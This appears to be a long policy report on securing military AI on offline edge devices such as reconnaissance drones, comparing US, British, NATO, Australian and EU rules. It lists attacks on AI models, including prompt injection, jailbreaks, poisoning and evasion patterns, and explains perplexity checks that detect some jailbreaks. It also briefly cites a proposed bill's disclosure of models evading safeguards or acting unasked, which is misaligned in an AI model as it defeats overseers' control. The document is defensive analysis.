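Suppose version 7 of a brigade's recognition model mistakes farm trailers for rocket launchers, and engineers at headquarters train version 8 to fix this. On Monday they put it in a central repository, and the brigade downloads it to a maintenance laptop before going offline until Sunday. On Wednesday the brigade installs version 8 on its drones. On Friday the engineers discover that version 8 overlooks trucks under camouflage nets, so they withdraw it.

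| Step | Protection | Attack it stops | What fails without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Testers check the model and record its origin. | Someone slips an untested model into the repository. | Nothing, because this happens at headquarters. |
| Signing | Headquarters signs the model and a list of the software it needs. | Someone swaps the file on its way to the drone. | The drone can check the signature but cannot learn that someone has stolen the signing key. |
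| Attestation | The drone proves that it is running approved software. | Malware on the drone asks for the model. | The laptop has to make the check, using Monday's list. |
| Key release | Only a drone that passes gets the key to decrypt the model. | A thief copies the encrypted file. | The laptop has to carry the key. |
| Installation | The drone refuses versions below a set number. | An enemy reinstalls an old version with a known flaw. | The drone cannot tell whether a newer version exists. |
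| Logging | The drone signs and stores a record of its actions. | An intruder edits the record. | Nobody sees the record until the drone returns. |
| Reconnection | The network checks the drone before accepting its data. | An altered drone sends false reports. | The check has to wait until Sunday. |
| Withdrawal | A signed order tells drones to stop using version 8. | An enemy exploits the known fault. | The drones fly with version 8 for two more days. |

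Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a device is running approved software. Normally a server starts by sending the drone a random number, *r*. A protected chip in the drone calculates a digital fingerprint of its software, *h*, and signs both numbers with a secret key that stays inside the chip:

*s* = Sign( *r*, *h* )

The server checks the signature, confirms that *r* is the number it just sent, and looks for *h* on the approved list. Without *r*, malware could replay an answer the drone gave before it was infected. If everything matches, the server sends the model's key, encrypted so that only that drone's chip can decrypt it.

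Oesch and colleagues point out several gaps in this evidence. A fingerprint reported by an untrusted application proves little, since malware can report a false one. Measuring the main processor doesn't verify a separate AI chip attached to it. Even a sound measurement covers only one moment, so checking the drone's model before take-off doesn't prove that the same model labelled a truck an hour later. The protected chip may also fail against physical attacks on a captured drone.

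On Wednesday the laptop does the server's job, so it holds the key to version 8. A thief who broke into it could decrypt that version, but not later ones, whose keys are still at headquarters. The brigade could instead check every drone on Monday and release the keys then, each locked to one drone's chip. The laptop would then hold no usable key, but a drone that was dismantled that day would miss the check and have to keep version 7 until Sunday.

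The protection against old versions can prevent a unit from withdrawing a faulty model. The drone stores the lowest version number it will accept, and that number can only rise. If it rises to 8 on Wednesday and version 8 turns out to be faulty, the drone can't go back to version 7. Headquarters could reissue the old model as version 9, but the brigade would not receive it before Sunday. An offline unit would do better to keep both models on the drone and raise the number only after a trial period. An operator who noticed the missing trucks on Thursday could then switch back at once. During the trial, though, an enemy with access to the drone could also switch it back.

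The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance on edge AI that took effect in July 2026, recommends signing log entries and storing them until the device can send them. If each entry also contains the fingerprint of the one before, deleting one from the middle breaks the chain. Sending the log may take longer than recording it. Suppose a drone writes ten 200-byte entries a second and flies four hours a day. After five days, it has 144 megabytes from 20 hours of flight, which would take 32 hours to send over a weak radio link carrying 10 kilobits a second. The drone should therefore send its alarms by radio and the rest by cable at base.

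A withdrawal order, by contrast, is only a few hundred bytes, so a brigade that cannot download a new model might still receive it in a short satellite message or on a courier's memory card.

### Zero trust without a network

Zero trust is a design in which the system checks every user, device and request each time, whatever network the request comes from. In an office, those checks rely on central services with current records, such as whose access was cancelled an hour ago. An offline tablet can still check a soldier's card and PIN, the signature on a file, and whether a request fits the rules stored on the tablet, but it cannot detect that someone's access has been cancelled since it last connected. On a disconnected device, zero trust therefore means checking every request against the latest information the device has, and limiting how old that information may become.

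The Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, published in November 2025, applies even to systems with no lasting connection to any network. Insiders, memory sticks and temporary connections can still let an attack in, and the department warns that isolation can create a false sense of security. The guidance lists 105 activities, 84 for the minimum, or "target", level and 21 for the advanced level, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*. The equivalent list for office and data-centre systems has 152 activities, which the US National Security Agency has sorted into five phases (NSA, 2026). Aaron Bishop, the Department of the Air Force's chief information security officer, told Breaking Defense that a separate list is needed because the controls for a laptop don't carry over unchanged to the small computers that run industrial equipment.

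This guidance covers the electricity supply to a weapon system but not the weapon's internal targeting or firing systems. Congress, however, had told the Pentagon in a 2022 defence act to develop a zero trust strategy that included weapons (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025). In December 2025 DefenseScoop reported plans for a second version of the strategy that would extend to weapons. It would keep the same two levels but require different results for each type of system, which is close to a consistent security footprint.

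The operational technology guidance is also a poor fit for drones because it relies on fences, locks and guards for physical protection. The department warns that its controls may not be enough if an attacker gets physical access, which is what happens when a drone comes down in enemy territory. Canada's guidance is more useful because, although written for civilian organisations, it assumes that devices may operate in public or uncontrolled places, and it covers theft, tampering and misleading camera input. The Canadian centre calls its advice a baseline and wants additional controls wherever a failure would have severe consequences.

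One objection to zero trust in weapons is that it can slow them down. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute studied this problem for the Air Force. The university's *Software Engineering Institute Researchers Rethink Cybersecurity for Modern Defense* explains that authentication and encryption can delay a system's responses, and that controls suited to a parked aircraft may be too slow or restrictive for one on a high-speed rescue mission.

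How much security checks slow a device depends largely on when they run. A drone that analyses 30 video frames a second has about 33 milliseconds for each. A 10-millisecond check on every frame would use almost a third of that time, while a two-second check before take-off would hardly matter. Moving checks to the ground leaves the drone without them during the flight, but on a 30-minute flight that is a short period.

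### How long should an offline credential last?

A credential is a digital pass that lets a device or user do certain things until it expires. If a drone's credential lasts 72 hours, its unit can keep using the drone for three days without a network, but an enemy who captures the drone just after the credential is renewed may be able to use that access for just as long.

Suppose a unit has records of how long its past outages lasted, and its drones renew their credentials just before each outage. The percentages below are invented, but a real unit could calculate its own.

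| Credential lifetime | Outages the unit gets through | Longest possible use by a captor |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 60% | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 80% | 24 hours |
| 72 hours | 95% | 72 hours |
| 168 hours | 99% | 168 hours |

Going from 24 hours to 72 would cut the share of outages that ground the drones from one in five to one in 20, but would give a captor two more days. Going from 72 hours to a week would help in only 4% of outages and give the captor another four days. On these figures, 72 hours is a reasonable choice. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends short-lived credentials where possible, with attestation before each renewal in systems that need more assurance. It does not specify how many hours credentials should last.

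A unit can reduce the danger by giving each drone separate credentials for the wider military network and for nearby devices. A drone can't use the wider network while it is offline, so that credential can expire within an hour or two while barely disrupting the unit. The drone can get a new one by passing a check when it reconnects. The credential for exchanging data with nearby drones and tablets is harder to limit to a short period, because the unit needs it most when the wider network is down. Until it expires, a captor could use it to send the unit false reports.

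Headquarters can also cancel a captured drone's credential, but offline tablets will not receive the cancellation. The Canadian centre advises organisations to prepare to erase lost devices remotely, but a captor can block the signal by putting the drone in a metal box. A credential that expires on its own needs no signal, but it does need a clock that the captor cannot set back. Many devices take the time from satellite navigation, so false signals could make credentials expire early across a whole unit. A drone should therefore keep its own protected clock and reject sudden corrections. Its credential could also be limited to a set number of flights, such as 20.

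When a credential expires, the drone could lose automatic target labels first and keep sending plain video to its operator. A commander might also need to extend credentials in the middle of a battle. In *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, Harper (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who directs the Pentagon's network agency, DISA, has described a design that would allow this. Commanders could accept extra risk in sharing data, but only within their own area. Stanton said he would not let a corps commander's "dirty data" into the wider network. Data would have to pass through a security device before it entered the rest of SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network.

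Under that design, the brigade could extend its drones' credentials by two days and keep using their reports, while other SIPRNet users would see only what the security device let through. The device is the weak point because it can check a report's sender and format but may be unable to verify that the truck in the report exists.

### Protections that stay behind

A model in an approved cloud relies heavily on protections it inherits from that cloud. Suppose the brigade's model first runs in a data centre, where it sorts stored drone video. Its security file lists six inherited protections: guards at the door, a login service, patching, monitoring for intruders, log storage and backups. The Army then copies the model to a computer in a command vehicle to run it closer to the drones, but all six protections stay in the data centre.

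The vehicle may have substitutes. Disk encryption can provide part of the protection that the guards did, and soldiers can log in with a card and PIN. Someone still has to check all six entries against what the new host provides. If the entries are marked only "inherited", the file will look complete after the move even though the protections have gone. A better file would name the provider of each protection, so that a change of host automatically reopens the entry.

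Some of the evidence about the model itself may also no longer apply after the move. To fit a model on a small computer, engineers often compress its weights, for example from 16 bits each to 8. This halves the size of the weights but can change the model's answers. It also changes the digital fingerprint, so the original signature no longer matches. The compressed model therefore needs its own tests and signature.

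### What is practical on each device

The controls that a server, a tablet and a small drone can support differ widely. A realistic set might look like this:

| | Server | Tablet | Small drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Full security software, with staff on watch | Lighter software that can isolate the tablet by itself | A few fixed rules, such as an alarm if a fingerprint changes |
| Encryption | All disks, with keys in separate hardware | The whole device, unlocked with a card and PIN | The model and stored data, with keys tied to the drone's chip |
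| Patching | Within days, after tests on a duplicate | At the next connection or return to base | Between flights, from a signed file |
| Logging | Detailed records, sent at once | Logins and actions, stored and sent later | Alarms, software versions and main decisions |
| Fallback | Another server takes over | Stored maps and voice radio | The operator flies without the model, or the drone returns to base |

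Because of these differences, officials should word a common minimum so that every system can meet it. If a drone is offline for a week, staff cannot meet a rule that they detect an intruder within an hour. An Air Force official quoted in the Association of Defense Communities' *Air Force Moving Forward with Zero Trust Cyber Policy from Pentagon* (2025) described the same problem with disconnected industrial systems, which staff "can't see" every day. It would work for all three to require that other systems accept a device's data only after the device has passed a check. Similarly, "patch before reconnecting" is a better rule for a drone than "patch within seven days".

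The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives separate advice to small organisations and to specialists. The specialists describe normal behaviour for each class of device and write detection rules from that. Armed forces could divide the work similarly, with a central team doing this once for each type of drone, since an infantry platoon has neither the time nor the expertise. The platoon would still have to operate the result, and Stanton warned that expecting a command to run a complex zero trust system without training "is a dream". He also argued that the Pentagon must standardise its architecture before it can safely automate changes, because an automatic change can have unexpected effects on a system that nobody fully understands.

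### Old hardware

Some equipment is too old for any of the columns above. Federal News Network reported that adding zero trust to some existing weapons is nearly impossible, though the Pentagon still meant to cover the ordinary computers that support them. In Booz Allen's *The Zero Trust Imperative*, 56% of the federal officials surveyed named old industrial systems that cannot support modern controls among the biggest barriers. Booz Allen sells consulting on the subject, but government engineers describe the same problem. An ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline, and CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the Department of War and other agencies, rejects the blanket use of office controls as "neither reasonable nor feasible".

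Engineers usually put the missing protection in front of the device. For example, if a ship's radar has a computer too old for security software, they could connect it to the command system through a small modern gateway that requires a login, records every connection and lets only radar tracks out. If the radar never needs to receive data, a data diode, hardware that passes information in only one direction, can block all attacks from the network.

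The gateway makes up for the radar's missing access controls, but not for its inability to detect changes to its own software. If an intruder has already altered the radar's computer, false tracks will pass through the gateway in the correct format. The command system would need a second radar or another kind of sensor to expose them.

The crew also needs a way to bypass the gateway if it fails in combat. The Department of War requires "break-glass" mechanisms for industrial equipment, with safeguards against misuse, that return devices to older, insecure communication when a critical mission depends on it. On the ship, a physical switch that sets off an alarm and marks the tracks as less trusted would be safer than a software command, which an intruder might be able to send.

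Replacing the equipment is the lasting solution, but it will take years. In slides from the Pentagon's zero trust office, Resnick (2025) gave fiscal 2030 as a notional date for operational technology to reach the target level, three years after office systems.

### Several classification levels

A drone may collect unclassified pictures for a model that runs on a secret network, and engineers may then want to send an improved model back to the drone. Moving the pictures onto the secret network carries different risks from moving the model off it.

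When data moves up to a more secure network, the main danger is that a file carries an attack. A cross-domain system, which controls transfers between networks of different classification, can check each picture's format and rebuild it as a clean file, which removes many kinds of hidden code. Finch argues in *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network* that such systems let classified models learn safely from data gathered on less secure networks. Finch works for Everfox, which sells cross-domain technology. His argument holds better for malware than for poisoned data, because a picture of a tank with a yellow square and a false label is still a valid file.

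Moving a model down from the data centre to a device risks leaking secrets. Unlike a secret sentence in a report, what a model's weights reveal about the secret pictures used in training can't be found by reading them. Unless tests show otherwise, it is safer to classify the model at the same level as its training data. It may then be too sensitive for a cheap drone that the enemy will probably capture. The alternative is to train the drone's model only on unclassified pictures and accept that it may be less accurate.

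A one-way link also interferes with attestation, because the server has to send the drone a random number and receive an answer. If data can only flow up to the secret network, a server on the drone's own network has to make the check and pass the result upwards. Withdrawal orders may have to travel down from the secret network, because engineers there may discover the fault. An order in a fixed format, containing little more than a version number and a signature, is much easier to clear for release than a written explanation.

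### Allies' equipment

Suppose an allied battalion wants to send its drones' reports to the brigade. The ally may refuse to reveal what software its drones run, and American engineers cannot install their own security software on them. The ally could run the attestation server itself and send the brigade a signed statement that a drone passed its check at 09:00. The brigade would learn nothing secret about the drone, but it would depend on the ally's standard and on the security of the ally's server. The two forces would have to agree beforehand on what counts as passing and how soon a result expires.

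The Department of War lets only government-supplied devices connect to industrial systems, unless a command authority approves an exception that states how much risk is acceptable. A coalition headquarters could not operate if every allied tablet needed its own exception, but it could approve a type of tablet once and limit what it may do. The brigade might accept position reports from allied drones but refuse any file that could run as a program.

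Sending a model to an ally also raises the risk of capture, because the ally's drones will crash too. The brigade should give those drones a separate key and, if it has the resources to test one, a different variant of the model.

### Who decides whether a substitute is good enough?

The Department of War allows substitutes in many places. For example, if an industrial system cannot use the approved login service, its owner must document the risk and add other controls that maintain an "equivalent security posture". If an activity makes no sense for a system, the assessor or designer can remove it from that system's requirements after recording the reason. The department recommends that people with authority over the system make these judgements, working closely with its operators and with security specialists.

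Those people are well placed to judge whether a control would break the machine. But they also pay for the stricter option, so they should not decide alone whether a substitute protects everyone else. The system's owner could show that the standard control is impractical, while the authorising official for the network that receives the data decides whether the substitute is equivalent.

"Equivalent" should mean that the substitute stops the same attack, from the same kind of attacker, for as long as necessary. A locked server room can replace some encryption if the threat is an opportunistic thief, but a locked vehicle cannot do so for long if the enemy might capture it and spend a month trying to break into its computer. Approval for a substitute should also lapse when the system moves or gains a new connection, since either change can invalidate the original reasoning.

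Even on a small drone, there is little reason to accept a substitute for some protections. The drone's computer can check a model's signature in seconds, and giving each drone its own key costs far less than replacing a whole fleet's keys after one drone is captured.

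## Which rules set the security standard, and how binding are they?

The Pentagon's general rules for securing computers are mandatory, but most of its detailed advice on securing AI is optional. Congress ordered the Pentagon to issue a binding AI security policy by June 2026, but there is no public record that it has done so. An official deciding whether a drone's substitute protection is "equivalent" must therefore rely mostly on rules meant for other equipment.

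How much a rule achieves also depends on whom it binds. A statute can order the Secretary of War to write a policy, but that order alone doesn't change the settings on an Army tablet. A Pentagon instruction binds the services, and a contract clause binds a company. Guidance isn't binding, although it often repeats rules that are.

### The Tailoring Guide

The main American document is still DoD's AI tailoring guide, whose second version is dated 14 July 2025. It covers every AI system that DoD operates, or that a contractor operates for it, from purchase to disposal. It isn't retroactive, but DoD wants organisations to apply it when they upgrade older systems and at their annual security reviews.

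The guide relies on an existing catalogue of controls, CNSSI 1253, which is the US government's standard for national security systems. Controls are individual safeguards, such as keeping a log of logins. The catalogue builds on a list of about 1,000 controls and enhancements from NIST, the US standards institute. System owners first rate separately the harm from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability as low, moderate or high. Each of the 27 possible combinations has its own starting set of controls. If the Army and the Navy both rated a drone's recognition model high for integrity and moderate for the other two, they would start from the same set.

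The systems could still end up with different protections, because their owners then add and remove controls to suit the mission. DoD helps owners by matching controls to attacks on AI. It takes the list of attacks largely from ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. DoD's suggested controls include integrity checks on the model and continuous monitoring, though headquarters cannot monitor a drone while it is offline.

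A 2023 memo made the control catalogue compulsory for all Pentagon systems. The guide is only "tailoring guidance and best practices", and the people responsible for a system decide which of its suggestions are appropriate and feasible. Where DoD uses "must" in the guide, the requirement comes from an instruction the guide cites, usually the one on risk management. The Pentagon announced a replacement for its risk management process in September 2025.

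Each organisation may set its own risk tolerance, but it may not skip steps in the risk process or accept "unmanageable risks", and it must record every departure in the system's security plan. However, an authorising official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system at all, as long as someone justifies this in writing.

Two requirements push towards consistency. DoD organisations must hold their suppliers to the same security standards as themselves. An AI system that exchanges data with an outside system also needs a written agreement that describes the exchange and states who has authority over it. That agreement would be a natural place to set a minimum security standard for both sides, but DoD does not ask for this.

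DoD leaves zero trust out of the guide on the grounds that zero trust helps protect data whether or not AI is involved. That reasoning works for a file server, where the same check works for any user, but the omission leaves a gap for agents. Someone has to decide whether an agent checking an officer's inbox gets all of the officer's access or only part of it.

The guide's advice on edge computing mainly covers where to file the evidence. If a device has its own authorisation, the model's test results go into the device's authorisation file. If officials approved the device as part of a larger system, the results go into that system's file. For weapons, DoD refers readers to a separate set of requirements for control systems. The edge computing advice does not discuss what should change when an enemy might capture the device.

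### What Congress ordered

Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), it gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a single cybersecurity policy for AI across the department. The policy has to address threats including:

- model serialisation attacks, in which opening a model file runs an attacker's program
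- model tampering
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction, meaning theft of the weights or the making of a working imitation
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules
- supply-chain attacks

It must also cover security throughout a system's life, the use of recognised industry frameworks, and staff training. It must set standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring.

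The list omits evasion attacks, such as painting a pattern on a truck to fool a model, which neither tamper with the model nor leak its data. The word "including" allows the Pentagon to add evasion, and the required standards must make systems resilient against "unauthorized manipulation", which could cover evasion if read generously. Even so, the list covers the threats to a chat tool much better than those to a drone.

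Section 1512 also required a review of the Pentagon's current practices, with a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps and assess the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from companies in "foreign countries of concern". The review could reveal whether staff use unapproved chatbots, which security measures on GenAI.mil would not protect.

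*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is the provision that applies to companies. It directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, then write the resulting practices into its contract rules or take similar action. The requirements would apply to any contractor that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system, and would cover the weights, source code, training data and software used to test the model. A cloud company that only stored the weights of a drone's AI model would have to protect them, although its requirements should be narrower than the developer's.

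The framework must deal with insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft. Its strictest level should give protection similar to that of national security systems. It must also give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to attract the most capable attackers. That priority makes sense for large language models, but the theft of a small recognition model is also serious, because one stolen copy endangers a whole fleet. The framework is also supposed to make security proportional to the harm from theft or tampering, and the Pentagon could use that rule to give such models stronger protection.

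Congress told the Pentagon to weigh this protection against how much it would slow AI down. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the Pentagon to lean towards speed, as Hegseth did in his January 2026 AI strategy. They think Congress may have to keep checking that the Pentagon takes threats such as tampering seriously.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status update to Congress, which was due on 16 June 2026. The framework is meant to extend existing schemes, including the contractor certification scheme, whose next phase the Pentagon suspended in July.

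#### Related provisions

Other parts of the same act affect how consistent the rules will be. Section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or from covered countries such as China and Russia, but allows case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 6601 orders the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states.

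Section 866 concerns the whole defence industry. It gave the Pentagon until 1 June 2026 to standardise its cybersecurity requirements for contractors and cut the number of contract-specific rules, according to the law firm Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*. A small company that sells the same camera software to the Army and the Navy would benefit from one set of rules. Annual progress reports are due from 31 December 2026.

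Section 1533 comes closest to setting a common standard for models. It creates a team to write one assessment framework, including security requirements, for the whole department by June 2027. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. However, Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year within the department. A targeting model with 300 operators would not count, even if its mistakes could kill people. They also note that the timetable is slow compared with how quickly companies release new models.

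### Have the policy and the report appeared?

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of either the policy due in June or the report due in August. The Pentagon may still have met the deadlines with restricted versions, because the report goes to congressional committees and the law does not require publication. But a policy that outsiders can't find is of little use to a supplier trying to meet it or an ally deciding whether to connect its drones.

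About three weeks before the August deadline, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described the report as still outstanding. On the day of the deadline, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance called "Accelerated Mission Software", according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). It covers writing software with the help of AI, and nothing public identifies it as the section 1512 policy.

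Training is one required element that has seen visible progress. In November 2026 Mark Gorak, a senior official in Davies' office, announced that AI would become a training requirement for every cybersecurity role (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). Section 1512 requires training in spotting weaknesses specific to AI, but Gorak did not make clear whether staff would learn to defend models or mainly to use them. He also said the cyber workforce was short of 24,000 people out of about 240,000, so some units may have nobody available to apply a new policy.

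Congress gave itself little power to enforce these deadlines. Section 1509 of the same act limited funds for a programme to connect the services' command systems until the Pentagon delivered a framework for guiding the investment, but sections 1512 and 1513 contain no such condition. If the Pentagon is late, the committees can hold hearings, demand briefings or add a penalty to the next year's bill.

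The Pentagon's experience with an earlier AI policy suggests that issuing a security policy would not be enough. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the department's rules on responsible AI, which set ethical and safety principles. The central AI office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. Under a related strategy, they are supposed to proceed according to maturity levels that they assess themselves. GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that the AI office define who does what in its coordinating forum and how often the forum meets. These rules are broader than cybersecurity, but a security policy with the same division of labour could run into the same problems.

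### The White House documents

President Trump signed two relevant documents in June 2026. One of them, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, aims to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence and rejects the idea that security requires a licensing system for AI developers, according to the Washington Examiner. Better network defence would not stop evasion attacks or prompt injection.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 followed on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace one, but each additional supplier is another company that an enemy could compromise. Faster buying therefore makes a common security test more valuable.

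The memorandum also ordered that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, be updated within 90 days and reviewed yearly after that. The directive's 2023 edition requires these weapons to have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity protections. It is the closest thing the Pentagon has to a binding rule about captured AI devices, but it does not cover unarmed drones, which may carry the same recognition model as armed ones.

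Officials can also ask to skip the directive's usual review when there is an urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of granting such a waiver. They want the Pentagon to notify Congress again if a waiver lasts longer than planned.

### Bills that are not yet law

Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how often its AI systems fail or come under attack. A House subcommittee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House Armed Services Committee), proposed requiring the Pentagon to set up a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, both in systems being developed or tested and in those already in use.

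Such a programme could greatly improve consistency. If an Army unit found that a pattern on a roof hid trucks from its drones, a Navy unit flying the same model could learn of it from a report. At present, the Navy unit might find out only when its own drones miss a truck. An enemy who read the reports would also learn which tricks work, so the programme would need to restrict access to them.

The same draft would have created a framework for approving and deploying AI models quickly on the department's shared platforms. It would also have expanded a trial of near real-time cyber monitoring on weapons to include at least three more weapon types. That trial matters for edge devices because it should show how much monitoring a vehicle or aircraft can support.

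The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language for the final act, and the House released its own version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two versions still differed. None of it, including the incident reporting programme, was law at that point.

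The December text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) keeps a section on modernising weapons and hardening them against cyberattacks. It adds a trial of automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. These tools search an organisation's storage for sensitive data and check who can open it. They could help with the risk of an agent combining leave, dental and railway records, but only if someone specifies which combinations are sensitive.

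A separate Senate bill, introduced by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, is aimed at large AI suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main requirements for companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report national security incidents, such as theft of a model's weights | 72 hours after discovery |
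| Report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour | 7 days after finding that the issue is material |
| Certify that earlier disclosures are still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

The companies would also have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their weights, and past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without being asked. This would give the Pentagon information it can't get by testing a model from outside. The seven-day limit starts only once the company has found that the problem is material, so a company could spend a month investigating before the seven days began.

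The threshold also leaves out most suppliers. A small firm that trains a recognition model for $5 million would not have to send the Pentagon any of these reports, even if every drone in a division ran its model. Lowering the threshold to $5 million would burden small companies with few security staff. A better rule would base the duty on both the contract's value and the number of military systems that depend on the product.

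### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain puts more weight on making a named person responsible. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to all the British services, and its first part is a directive they must follow. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. The directive also carries forward a 2022 principle that AI-enabled systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

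The ministry's Secure by Design policy, in force since July 2023, covers cybersecurity more generally. It replaced one-off security accreditation and requires each project to manage its cyber risks from first design to disposal. A separate defence standard applies to suppliers, with four levels of requirements depending on the risk of the contract.

Secure by Design is firmer than the American guide because British project teams must follow it. But it consists mainly of principles, and each project still chooses controls to suit its own risks. The Royal Navy and the British Army could both comply and still protect the same model differently.

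NATO's rules on AI are less binding than its rules on classified information. Its members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability, and updated their AI strategy in 2024. These are political commitments. A NATO technical standard binds a country only once that country adopts it. NATO's security policy, however, requires accreditation for any system that handles NATO classified information, whether the alliance or a member owns the system. That policy covers the classified data in the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025. It would not cover an ally's drone that handled only unclassified video, even if the drone's reports ended up in Maven.

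The Australian Signals Directorate publishes the *Information Security Manual*, a detailed list of controls, and updates it several times a year. The manual is not legally binding in itself, but government policy requires departments, including Defence, to apply it according to their risks. An official must authorise each system before it operates, much as in the United States.

The manual has also had controls specific to language models. One, added in 2024, tells developers to measure the perplexity of users' prompts, which is roughly how surprising a language model finds the text. For a prompt of *n* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i* before seeing it,

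perplexity = ( *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ* )^(−1/*n*)

If the model assigns each token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and at one in 1,000 it is 1,000. Some jailbreaks add a string of near-random characters to a request, and checking for high perplexity can detect them. The check would do little against the supplier's email in the earlier example, because a polite sentence asking for a price list has low perplexity.

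### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a binding AI security rule, and defence has no equivalent. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their use or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must guard against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, evasion attacks and attacks on confidentiality.

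But Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or runs them. A company could therefore owe stronger legal duties for a camera system that controls access to a power station than for a similar one on a missile. The exclusion reflects EU members' view that defence is a national responsibility, and they can impose their own military rules. A system sold for both civilian and military use must still comply for its civilian use, so an army that buys it may benefit indirectly.

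### How the rules compare

| Rule | Force | Scope | Edge devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD tailoring guide | Guidance, citing binding instructions | All Pentagon AI systems | Mainly where to file the evidence |
| Section 1512 | Law, but no public sign of the policy | All Pentagon AI | Covered, but not separately |
| Section 1513 | Law, with no deadline for the framework | AI that the Pentagon acquires, and its contractors | Physical security and theft covered |
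| Order 14409 | Presidential order | Mainly AI for cyber defence | No specific rule reported |
| Memorandum 11 | Presidential order | Buying of AI models, and autonomous weapons policy | Indirectly, through weapons policy |
| Fiscal 2027 bill | Not law by 8 December 2026 | AI incidents and weapons monitoring, among other subjects | Trials on more weapons proposed |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposal | AI contracts of $100 million or more | Only if the supplier is large enough |
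| JSP 936 | Binding directive | AI across British defence | Same duties as other AI |
| Secure by Design | Binding policy | British defence projects | Each project decides |
| NATO AI principles | Political commitment | Members' military AI | No separate rule |
| Australian manual | Required by government policy, applied according to risk | Government computer systems | General rules for mobile equipment |
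| EU AI Act | Law, but excludes military-only AI | Civilian and dual-use AI | Same duties as other AI |

The largest gap is that no American rule now in force sets a minimum level of AI security that a system must meet before another service accepts its data. Section 1512 could fill this gap because it calls for one policy across the department, but not if that policy again leaves risk tolerance to each organisation.

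Several sets of rules leave gaps in their coverage of edge devices. The Pentagon's AI guide does not discuss the capture of such devices, its zero trust guidance for industrial equipment assumes a guarded site, and its autonomous weapons directive excludes unarmed drones.

The rules also cover some attacks much better than others. Contractors will eventually have to protect model weights and training data under section 1513, but neither that section nor section 1512 explicitly requires anyone to test a drone's model against a printed pattern designed to fool it. The Pentagon could add that requirement without a new law, because Congress made the list of threats in section 1512 open-ended.

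## How is the security of a defence AI system tested and approved?

The US Congress has not explicitly required anyone to test a drone's model against a printed pattern, so whether this happens depends on the people who prepare and approve each system. An authorising official makes the final decision on approval, using evidence that others have compiled. The steps below follow DoD's 2025 guide, but some may change because the Pentagon has announced a replacement for the underlying process.

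### One model's route to approval

Suppose the Army wants to field a new reconnaissance drone with a model that finds trucks. The drone's computer needs an authorisation to operate, and the evidence about the model goes into the file for that authorisation.

| Step | Who does the work | Who signs or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Categorisation | System and information owners, with data scientists and security staff | The authorising official decides on later changes. |
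| Choice of controls | The system owner and security team, who write a security plan | The authorising official approves the plan. |
| "Assess Only" review of the model | Its developers and the security team | Nobody issues a separate permit. The results go into the drone's file. |
| Scanning, hardening and retesting | Administrators fix the host, and data scientists retest the model | An independent assessor reviews the evidence. |
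| Plan for unresolved weaknesses | The system owner | The authorising official accepts or refuses the remaining risk. |
| Authorisation | The assessor reports on the whole file | The authorising official signs the permission. |
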